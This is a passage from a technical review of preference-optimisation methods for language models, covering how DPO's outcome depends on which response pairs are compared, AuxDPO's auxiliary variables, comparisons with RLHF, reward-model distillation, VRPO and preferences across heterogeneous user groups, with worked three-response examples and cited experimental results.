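PEPO needed two or three policies in its ensemble, depending on the model, for its win rate to level off with further training instead of collapsing. Too many policies made the results worse on some models, because each policy had fewer pairs to learn from. PEPO also generates text more slowly than DPO, and its training produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

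PEPO's guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, measured against whatever distribution produced the data. But the proof applies only to the tabular case, with a separate probability for every response, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. For language models that number is so large that the bound is useless in practice, and Barla and colleagues leave the extension to general policy classes as an open problem. The evidence that PEPO works for language models is therefore experimental. In a neural network, policies that start from the same model may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction, from "Never" through "No" to "Yes", in which case combining them in an ensemble will not correct the error.

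Pessimism can also discard good extrapolation. In the three-response example, no pair contained the third response, so the coverage constant in PEPO's guarantee is infinite for any policy that produces that response, and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Ordinary DPO finds this response, which is the best of the three.

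## Which pairs are compared, and how often

Coverage concerns which responses the data include, but a dataset can include every response and still compare some pairs far more often than others. This imbalance would hardly matter for a model that could express any reward, because extra comparisons of a pair would only make an already correct estimate more precise. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can matter a great deal when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true reward, because DPO then has to compromise between pairs and the comparison counts determine the compromise.

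### DPO as a weighted projection

Suppose labellers compare responses i and j to the same prompt n_ij times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true rewards give the probability p_ij that a labeller prefers i. The policy's implicit rewards give their own probability for the same event, q_ij. With enough labels, a fraction p_ij of them favour i, so the pair contributes this much to the DPO loss:

n_ij × [ −p_ij log q_ij − (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij) ]

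The expression in brackets splits into two parts:

H(p_ij) + KL( p_ij ‖ q_ij )

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the labels, and KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence for two outcomes, p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p) / (1 − q) ]. The entropy depends only on the labellers, so training cannot change it. Minimising the DPO loss therefore means minimising

Σ n_ij × KL( p_ij ‖ q_ij )

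over all the rewards that the policy can express.

Gopalan and colleagues describe this geometrically. The rewards that a policy can express form a curved surface inside the much larger space of all reward functions, and DPO projects the true reward onto that surface. If the true reward lies on the surface, one policy makes every term zero, and the counts don't affect the result. If it lies off the surface, reducing the error on one pair can increase the error on another, and the policy fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest. The derivation is exact and holds for any β.

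### Three responses and one adjustable weight

The paper's main example has a single prompt and three responses with true rewards [1, 2, 0]. The policy has one adjustable weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to [e^θ, e^−θ, 1]. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the policy's mean reward is 1.

Apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison, the implicit rewards are [βθ, −βθ, 0]. They always place response 3 exactly halfway between the other two, whereas its true reward is below both. No value of θ can correct this. Each pair, taken alone, leads to a different value of βθ:

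| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | βθ that fits the pair exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 minus response 2 | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| Response 1 minus response 3 | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| Response 2 minus response 3 | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 dominate the data, βθ approaches 1. The labels correctly favour response 1, but the model can raise response 1 above response 3 only by increasing θ, which also lowers response 2. With β at 10, θ is 0.1 and the three probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. Response 2, the best of the three, is now the least likely, and the mean reward has fallen from 1 to 0.968.

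Other comparison counts give different results. The values below come from setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero. The last row shows the policy that maximises the RLHF objective J when the reward is known exactly. Its βθ approaches −0.5 as β grows.

| Comparisons of 1 and 2 : 1 and 3 : 2 and 3 | βθ | Mean reward at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.968 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.40 | 0.987 |
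| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 1.014 |
| RLHF optimum | −0.53 | 1.018 |

Training moves θ in the wrong direction if more than about 65% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3 and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs.

DPO misses the best policy in this example even though labels are unlimited, their proportions exactly match the Bradley–Terry model, and the optimiser finds the true minimum. Coverage is also excellent, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. No policy can make any response more than three times as likely as that, so the global coverage constant is 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the best policy. This doesn't contradict the guarantee by Song and colleagues, because that guarantee assumes the implicit reward has a small average error, and no policy in this example satisfies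 that assumption.

The failure also goes beyond likelihood displacement, because response 1 gains probability and response 2 loses it, although response 2 is better.

### How the counts arise

Gopalan and colleagues initially assume that the reference policy generates both responses in each pair. A uniform reference policy would produce the three pairs equally often, and with equal counts DPO improves the mean reward. The reversal therefore requires a dataset built another way. Reused datasets qualify because their responses come from other models. Their counts are also very uneven in a trivial sense, because a typical dataset compares each response with one other response, so nearly all possible pairs have a count of zero.

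More generally, sampling both responses from the reference policy, as the original DPO recipe does, brings DPO close to the RLHF optimum when rewards differ little and β is large. For small reward differences, KL(p ‖ q) is approximately one eighth of the squared gap between the true and implicit reward differences. With this sampling, the weighted sum is then proportional to the variance, under the reference policy, of the true reward minus the implicit reward, so minimising it is an ordinary least-squares fit. For large β, this fit gives the same policy as the RLHF optimum that Gopalan and colleagues derive. In the example, the fit gives βθ = −0.5, while DPO with equal counts gives −0.43 because the logistic function flattens out at larger differences.

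Equal counts do not have this advantage when the reference policy isn't uniform. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. With β at 1 and equal counts, DPO lowers θ to 1.57, and the mean reward falls from 0.899 to 0.869. Response 2 is so rare that most of the probability response 1 loses goes to response 3, the worst one. If the reference policy had generated the pairs, most comparisons would have been between responses 1 and 3. That imbalance did harm under a uniform reference policy, but here it would have led DPO to raise θ, and the mean reward would have risen to about 0.93.

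Which comparison counts are safe thus depends on the true rewards, which were supposed to be learned from the labels. In the conference talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) says that there is in general no way to predict whether DPO will produce a good or a bad outcome. This motivates AuxDPO, a modification of DPO by Gopalan's group that adds adjustable terms to the implicit reward.

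DPO can still do worse than RLHF when the pairs are sampled from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues find cases where this happens even with unlimited data, because the policy cannot express the optimum. According to Gopalan and colleagues, however, that counterexample uses a special symmetric reward for which DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, which is a milder failure than making it worse.

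### Reward models make the same compromise

RLHF did well in the three-response example because it had the exact reward. In practice, it has to estimate the reward from the same pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the projection result for any reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A reward model that cannot express the true preferences is therefore also a compromise, weighted by how often each pair is compared.

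They checked this with synthetic preferences that no single reward could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward came about as close to the predicted projection as it did when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. But its predicted preference probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the Bradley–Terry preferences. More data brought the learned reward closer to the projection, which was itself wrong about some pairs.

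RLHF therefore has an advantage only if the policy is the more restricted of the two models, and Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in turn. Because the value of a token depends on how the reference policy would continue from there, a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

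The experiments tested the effect of capacity in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. With the first half of the policy's layers frozen and the exact reward given to RLHF, RLHF outperformed an online version of DPO. With the policy fully trainable and only the reward model's last block and output layer trainable, DPO outperformed RLHF. The experiments used three random seeds and a small, old model, and they did not vary how often each pair appeared. They show that restricted capacity can make the two methods perform differently in a real language model, which is one of the two parts of the argument about counts.

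### Small β and billions of weights

Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large for most of their analysis, though not for the projection result. This lets them approximate the curved surface of expressible rewards with a flat one that touches it at the reference policy. When β is large, small changes in the weights can produce implicit rewards of the required size. The change in the weights and the error from ignoring the curvature both shrink in proportion to 1/β.

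Common settings for β are about 0.03 to 0.1. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), for example, uses 0.1 to train on Anthropic's dialogue data. At such values the policy can move far from the reference policy, and the flat approximation is not guaranteed to hold.

This objection does not apply to the three-response example, because its implicit reward differences are exactly proportional to θ and so have no curvature. For a given set of counts, the best value of βθ is the same at every β, so a smaller β only requires a larger change in θ. The table gives the probability of the best response, followed by the mean reward.

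| β | Only 1 and 3 compared | Equal counts | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.1%, 0.968 | 34.8%, 1.014 | 35.1%, 1.018 |
| 1 | 9.0%, 0.845 | 48.1%, 1.167 | 66.4%, 1.418 |
| 0.1 | almost 0%, 1.000 | 98.6%, 1.972 | almost 100%, 2.000 |

At β = 0.1, the lopsided data reduce the probability of the best response to about two in a billion, whereas equal counts raise it to 98.6%. The mean reward under the lopsided data hardly differs from the reference policy's, because nearly all the probability is on response 1, whose reward is 1. But the mean rewards under the two datasets now differ by almost 1, compared with 0.05 at β = 10. So in this example, realistic values of β make the counts more important. For a neural network, whose surface is curved, the theory doesn't establish whether the effect grows or shrinks.

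A more serious objection is that the compared pairs are typically far fewer than the model's weights, as Gopalan and colleagues themselves note. The counts affect the minimum of the loss only if the policy cannot fit all the compared pairs at once. A dataset of 250,000 pairs imposes 250,000 conditions, one for each reward difference, on a model that may have 8 billion weights. A large model cannot express every reward function over all possible texts, but the DPO loss includes only the pairs in the dataset, and the model may well be able to fit all of those. The counts would then not affect the minimum, just as they don't when the true reward is expressible.

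Real training, however, rarely reaches that minimum. With one label per pair there may be no minimum to reach, and engineers often stop after one or a few passes through the data. By then, common kinds of comparison have contributed more gradient steps than rare ones. Thousands of pairs may also compare a longer answer with a shorter one, with some labels favouring the longer answer and others the shorter, and a model that generalises across these pairs will partly average their labels. Comparison frequencies could therefore influence even a model with more than enough weights, because of limited training and similarities between pairs, which the three-response example doesn't represent.

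### Evidence from trained models

The ideal test would keep the prompts, responses and labellers fixed, change only how often each pair appears, and train a large model with DPO on each version. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) ran a similar test on a neural-network reward model. They used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained the reward model on two preference datasets, one of which contained additional near-duplicates of some descriptions. The model gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward when trained on the original dataset, and descriptions about art the highest when the near-duplicates were included.

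When annotators have different tastes, no single reward fits them all, and the standard regularised fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data. Suppose romance beats art 65% of the time and food 60% of the time, and art beats food 80% of the time. With one description of each kind, romance averages 62.5% and art 57.5%. Adding a second, nearly identical description of the food changes the averages to 61.7% for romance and 65% for art. The annotators' preferences have not changed, but art now wins because the data contain more of the opponent it beats easily.

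Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours in the data, and this kept the rewards in their experiment roughly constant. They used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and draw no conclusion about how common near-duplicates are in practice. The experiment does show that frequency alone can change what a neural network learns from comparisons, even when the network isn't restricted to a single weight.

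For diverse users, the worst case can be much worse than a swap at the top. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) compares the best achievable average utility with the average utility a trained policy delivers. Depending on how the comparison pairs are sampled, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose the option they prefer, or even be unbounded. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, has a worst-case ratio that does not depend on the sampling. These bounds are for the most unfavourable populations, so they are a poor guide to typical ones.

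Real preference datasets differ in the way this theory would predict, but they also differ in other ways. Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. They also computed a "connectivity" score, which is low when two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons but still disagree about the test responses.

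| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two datasets that focus more on safety, despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. Other explanations are possible, because there were only four datasets and they also differ in their prompts and labellers. A better-controlled synthetic experiment kept the true reward fixed and varied only the distribution of the compared responses. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

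The same paper explains how the choice of pairs can even create the reward. Suppose a dataset builder draws chosen responses from one distribution and rejected responses from another, independently of each other. A Bradley–Terry model then fits the data perfectly, and the reward it recovers is

r(x, y) = log[ p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x) ]

If the builder of a dataset takes the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, an answer that the strong model gives three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not anyone prefers it. If the builder instead creates each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are no longer independent, and a single reward function may not fit the data.

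Language models trained on preference pairs seem to pick up whatever differences are common in them. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a response pair useful for training, compared the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses in several datasets with the feature differences between each model's answers before and after training. In general, the models learned differences in proportion to how common they were in the training pairs. Pairs sampled from the reference policy contained the highest share of desirable differences. This study is more relevant to the practical question than the reward-model experiments because it examines what the trained models write. But the datasets differed in their responses as well as in the proportions of each feature, so the comparison does not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of content.

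## Richer reward parameterisations

In the three-response example, DPO lowered the probability of the best response because its implicit reward could not represent the true reward. One remedy is to make the reward more flexible than the policy. AuxDPO, from Gopalan and colleagues, does this by adding adjustable numbers to the implicit reward during training, while RLHF uses a separate reward model. Neither method adds information about what labellers prefer, so any improvement must come from better use of the same pairs.

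### Rewards that lead to the same policy

A policy with few weights cannot respond to every detail of a reward. Gopalan and colleagues work out which details matter to RLHF when β is large and the policy therefore stays close to the reference policy. There, the expected reward changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, while the KL penalty grows with the square of that change. Balancing the two gives

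change in weights = (1 / β) · F⁻¹ · g(r)

g(r) = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π_ref

The gradient ∇ log π_ref(y | x) has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the response's log probability rises as that weight increases. The Fisher information matrix F is an average of products of these gradients, and it converts g(r) into a step of the right size.

The reward affects RLHF only through g(r), which has one entry per weight regardless of the number of responses. Two rewards with the same g(r) therefore lead to the same policy. Because g is linear, their difference δ satisfies g(δ) = 0, which means it lies in the null space of g. For example, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves g(r) unchanged, and this is the shift that cancelled in the derivation of DPO. When the policy is restricted, the null space also contains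 many other shifts.

In the three-response example, the gradients at the reference policy are 1, −1 and 0, and the responses are equally likely, so g(r) is one third of the first reward minus the second. The null space consists of all vectors whose first two entries are equal. The true reward splits into

[1, 2, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0]

The policy can express the first vector on the right by setting βθ to −0.5. This value is the RLHF optimum for large β. The second vector is in the null space and does not affect that optimum. DPO errs because it fits both vectors with a single weight.

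### The AuxDPO loss

AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset its own auxiliary variable δ, so n pairs add 2n variables. Training adjusts them together with the policy's weights to minimise

loss = average of −log σ( r_c − r_r + δ_c − δ_r ) + λ · ‖ average of δ · ∇ log π_ref ‖²

Here r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The second term estimates g(δ) from the training responses and penalises the variables for leaving the null space, with a strength set by λ. Without this penalty, the variables could fit the labels on their own and leave the policy little to learn.

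In the example, the policy and the variables together fit every pair:

| Pair | True reward difference | Policy's share | Auxiliary variables' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 minus response 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Response 1 minus response 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Response 2 minus response 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With AuxDPO, the number of comparisons for each pair no longer matters, because the loss doesn't have to trade one pair off against another. When β is 1 and there are ten times as many comparisons of responses 1 and 3 as of each of the other pairs, DPO reduces the mean reward from 1 to 0.90, while AuxDPO raises it to 1.20.

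AuxDPO still needs comparisons that connect all three responses. If labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, the auxiliary variables can supply whatever part of that one difference θ does not, so every value of θ fits the data. At β = 1, gradient descent from zero with equal step sizes would stop at θ = 0.4, which is closer to zero than DPO's 1 but still in the wrong direction. Real preference datasets, which compare each response only once, are closer to this case than to the one in the table.

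The large-β approximation also makes AuxDPO miss the exact RLHF optimum at β = 1. AuxDPO arrives at βθ = −0.5 for every β, but that optimum is close to −1 and has a mean reward of 1.42.

### Ranking and generation results

Gopalan and colleagues first tested whether the trained models ranked pairs correctly, by giving the chosen response a higher log probability than the rejected one. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. For MMLU-Pro, they treated the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. The table shows the change in ranking accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, relative to the untrained model.

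| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.2% | +14.3% | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +6.3% | +12.5% | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +11.3% | +22.2% | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons where the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark.

A model can rank answers well without being able to produce good ones, so a second test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro. This test included two other DPO variants: IPO, which aims for a finite margin between the two responses, and DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

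| Training data | Base model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The result is more striking for training on UltraFeedback, where DPO made the model worse at five of the ten subjects with separate scores, including law and history, while AuxDPO improved all ten. Both methods used the same pairs, so the pairs cannot be what held DPO to 27.1%. UltraFeedback is a general chat dataset and seems unlikely to have taught the model much law or chemistry. AuxDPO probably helped it to use knowledge it already had, or to answer in the expected format. The MMLU-Pro pairs could have taught it new knowledge, because their labels came from an answer key.

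### What the variables do in a large model

Each auxiliary variable belongs to one training response and is not used after training. AuxDPO can therefore affect new responses only through the policy's weights, and it does not improve coverage.

It is also unclear whether the variables can do what the theory requires in a large model. The condition g(δ) = 0 gives one equation per weight. Possible responses far outnumber the weights, so the null space over all of them is huge, but the loss estimates g(δ) from the training responses alone. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs gives 200,000 variables and 8 billion equations. If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, the only solution is to set every variable to zero, which reduces AuxDPO with an exact constraint to DPO.

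Under the same condition, DPO has no misspecification to correct on the training pairs, because small changes in the weights can already fit every pair.

A finite penalty allows non-zero variables, but their size depends on the length of the gradients. Suppose the gradients are orthogonal, λ is 1, there are 100,000 pairs and training has not changed the policy yet. If each gradient has length 10, the loss is lowest when δ_c exceeds δ_r by 6.4. The variables alone then give the label a probability of 99.8%, and the policy has almost nothing left to learn from the pair. If each gradient has length 1,000, the difference is only 0.18. In both cases the variables weaken the pair's effect on the policy. That might reduce overfitting or limit the damage from a wrong label, but the theory relies on a different mechanism.

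The implementation differs from this loss in that it applies the penalty to one batch at a time, keeps each variable between −1 and 1, and adds a small bonus for non-zero variables to avoid the trivial solution. It also multiplies the variables by β. When β is 0.1, a common setting, they can add at most 0.2 to a pair's margin, which reduces the pair's weight in the first update by about a tenth. This seems too little to explain a gain of 12 percentage points in generated answers.

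AuxDPO's results depend on λ. In-domain MMLU-Pro training improved the ranking accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by 45.8% at λ = 1 and 44.6% at λ = 10. At λ = 0.01 the improvement was 39.3%, about the same as DPO's 39.6%. So the null-space penalty appears to contribute to the gain, as the theory predicts. But the theory also implies that a strong enough penalty would turn AuxDPO back into DPO, and none of the tested values was that strong. It would help to know how large the auxiliary variables were at the end of training, and whether a fixed margin of similar size would work as well. For now, the benchmark results are stronger evidence for AuxDPO than the explanation for them is.

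The penalty also uses a lot of computing resources, because it needs the reference policy's gradient for every response. In one set-up with an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised memory use on most of the GPUs from about 29 to 82 gibibytes.

### When a separate reward model helps

A separate reward model learns from the labels without the policy's restrictions, but it has its own. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO on the RLHF objective J, assuming unlimited labels, exact optimisation and pairs sampled from the reference policy.

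| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy are both too restricted but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO give equal results, and online DPO can beat both. When only the policy is too restricted, online DPO may still do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective.

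Their example uses a restricted policy of the same form as the three-response example, but the true rewards are [1, 1, 0]. The policy can raise the probability of response 1 only by lowering that of response 2, and the two are labelled alike, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged at every β. With β at 0.1, RLHF would give one of the two good responses almost every time and raise the mean reward from 0.67 to nearly 1. AuxDPO would not help, because [1, 1, 0] lies entirely in the null space and the auxiliary variables would absorb all of it.

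DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. If the reward model must give response 3 a reward halfway between those of the other two, it learns the same reward for all three. RLHF then leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the optimum.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features determine part of the reward. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of about k log d / n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least about d / n, because its score for the first token must also account for how the reference policy would continue, which brings in the other features.

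The size of this advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% to 8% of a reward model's features matter. With 4,096 features of which 5% matter, k log d is about 1,700, so RLHF would need less than half as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The practical estimator they analyse also has a weaker guarantee, because its error falls only as 1/√n. In their experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward model did outperform DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

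### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each computes the reward. An explicit model applies a linear function to the hidden representation of the whole response. If that representation is fixed, one training step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

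h_new · ( h_chosen − h_rejected )

where each h is a hidden representation. Two responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the reward of a paraphrase moves with that of the original.

An implicit reward is built from token probabilities, so raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure" in the same position, even though they mean much the same. With fixed representations and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two unseen tokens. Both rewards start at zero, so they stay equal and the model's accuracy on the two tokens is exactly 50%. This is the same result as in the model without shared features, where the ratio between two unseen responses never changed. The explicit model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if their hidden representations are suitably arranged.

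The effect was extreme in a small experiment where the representations were free to change. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit models prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

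Realistic datasets produced a more mixed result. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
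| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording explains why implicit models failed on maths from another benchmark, but not why they did ten points better on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain the second result. An explicit reward model is therefore a better choice when new responses reword familiar content, but it is not clearly better when the subject changes.

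They also reject the explanation that implicit models rank poorly because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs and explicit models in 98.0%, but the implicit models could not generate a single correct route. A model can rank perfectly by a margin of m without making correct responses more than e^(m/β) times as likely as before. If m is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-billion response to about one in 45,000. A DPO-trained model can therefore judge responses better than its labellers and still be unable to write good ones.

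### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Training can pass an explicit reward model's scores to the policy without reinforcement learning. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model R to the preference pairs. They then train the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match those of R:

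loss = [ ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ) − ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]²

Here r is the implicit reward. The loss needs no preference labels, so the second stage can use any pair of responses that R can score. Engineers can compute the scores once, in advance.

Distillation is meant to address DPO's lack of a finite target margin when each pair has a single label. A larger β slows the growth of the margin but doesn't stop it. Distillation makes the target finite. If the reward model R gives the chosen response an 80% chance of winning, the target margin is log 4, even if the dataset contains only one label for that pair.

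When the policy cannot match R, the result of distillation still depends on how often each pair of responses is compared. In the three-response example, suppose R has learned [1, 2, 0] exactly. With ten times as many pairs of responses 1 and 3 as of each other pair, the squared loss is lowest at βθ = 0.4, the same mistake that DPO makes. With equal numbers of each pair, it is lowest at −0.5, the RLHF optimum for large β. Distillation does, however, let engineers choose the pairs without paying for more labels.

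Distillation also passes on any mistakes in the reward model R. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version, which trains the policy to improve as much as possible under the least favourable of a set of plausible reward models. In practice, this adds a KL penalty to the distillation loss. On unbiased preference data, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. On deliberately biased data it performed significantly better, especially in its pessimistic form.

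### Preference models without a scalar reward

All of these methods give each response a single number, so none can represent preferences that run in a cycle. A general preference model can, because it takes two responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. But every response in a cycle loses to another, so it is difficult to decide what the policy should aim for. For a symmetrical cycle of three responses, Nash learning would have the policy give each one a third of the time.

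Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a general preference model in a more limited role. Their method, VRPO (variance-reduced preference optimisation), still trains an ordinary policy with a scalar implicit reward. The general model is trained beforehand and supplies two corrections to the loss:

loss = loss on the real label − expected loss on the same pair under the general model + expected loss on fresh pairs from π_ref under the general model

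If the original pairs also came from the reference policy, the two corrections cancel on average but still make the estimate less noisy. Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces the part of the policy's shortfall caused by limited data. The part caused by misspecification stays the same, so with unlimited data VRPO and DPO would produce the same imperfect policy.

Even if the original pairs did not come from the reference policy, the first two terms of the formula cancel on average if the general model is accurate, leaving only the loss on fresh pairs from the reference policy. In the three-response example, this would move βθ from 0.40, the value under the lopsided counts, to −0.43, the value under equal counts. A flexible preference model can thus correct for a poor choice of pairs, though the policy still cannot express the true reward.

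On Anthropic's dialogue data, VRPO's responses beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, depending on the sampling temperature. The gain on a summarisation dataset was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a reference policy that did not match the source of the data. VRPO also trains on new responses that DPO does not use, so lower variance may not be the only reason for its advantage.

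### What comparisons cannot reveal about different groups

More flexible reward models cannot help when two different populations would produce the same labels. Suppose 70% of users prefer a long summary to a short one by a reward difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer the short one by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long summary wins 51.7% of comparisons, although the short one's average reward is 0.5 higher. A population in which everyone prefers the long summary by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%. If the labels are anonymous, no amount of data can show which population produced them, or therefore which summary has the higher average reward.

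In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this impossibility for any continuous preference model with at least two types of user. They argue that the natural goal for a single policy is the average reward across users, but accept that this is a social choice and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged groups more weight.

DPO instead learns to rank responses by Borda count, the average win rate that made near-duplicates matter in the experiment by Procaccia and colleagues. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, whose rewards for three responses are [6, 1, 4] and [3, 9, 4]. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4% while the other two stay equally common, DPO's top-ranked response changes from the second to the first.

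To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated different groups' rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

Knowing who gave each label makes the problem easier. Two labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much users' reward differences vary, and Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user labels every pair, and the types are equally common, a DPO-like loss that uses only the pairs on which all types agree can exactly recover the best policy for the average reward.

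Suppose one type of user prefers the first response by a reward difference of 4 and another prefers the second by 1. Both choose the first 26.4% of the time and the second 1.3% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is e³, where the exponent is the sum of the two reward differences, 4 − 1, and half of it is their average. But the users disagree in the other 72% of cases, which the loss discards. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore disagreements.

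One experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data and three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels instead of anonymous ones raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for explicit reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. A suggested way to use the disagreements as well is to train a separate reward model for each type of user, average the scores and relabel the pairs before running DPO. This requires knowing which users belong together, and training and storing a model for each group.

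## Whether the preferred responses set a ceiling on quality

A more flexible reward changes how training uses the preference pairs, but not the responses in them. Pan and colleagues argue that those responses matter most, the chosen ones far more than the rejected ones, and that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good a DPO-trained model can become. They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss and with experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments are good evidence that improving the chosen responses improves the model, but the formula implies a ceiling only in special cases.

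### The optimal policy in terms of the data

Pan and colleagues assume that each chosen response comes from a distribution p_chosen and each rejected response, independently, from another distribution p_rejected. As Pukdee and colleagues showed, the reward that fits such data is the log of the ratio p_chosen / p_rejected. Putting this reward into the closed form for the best policy gives the formula:

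π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

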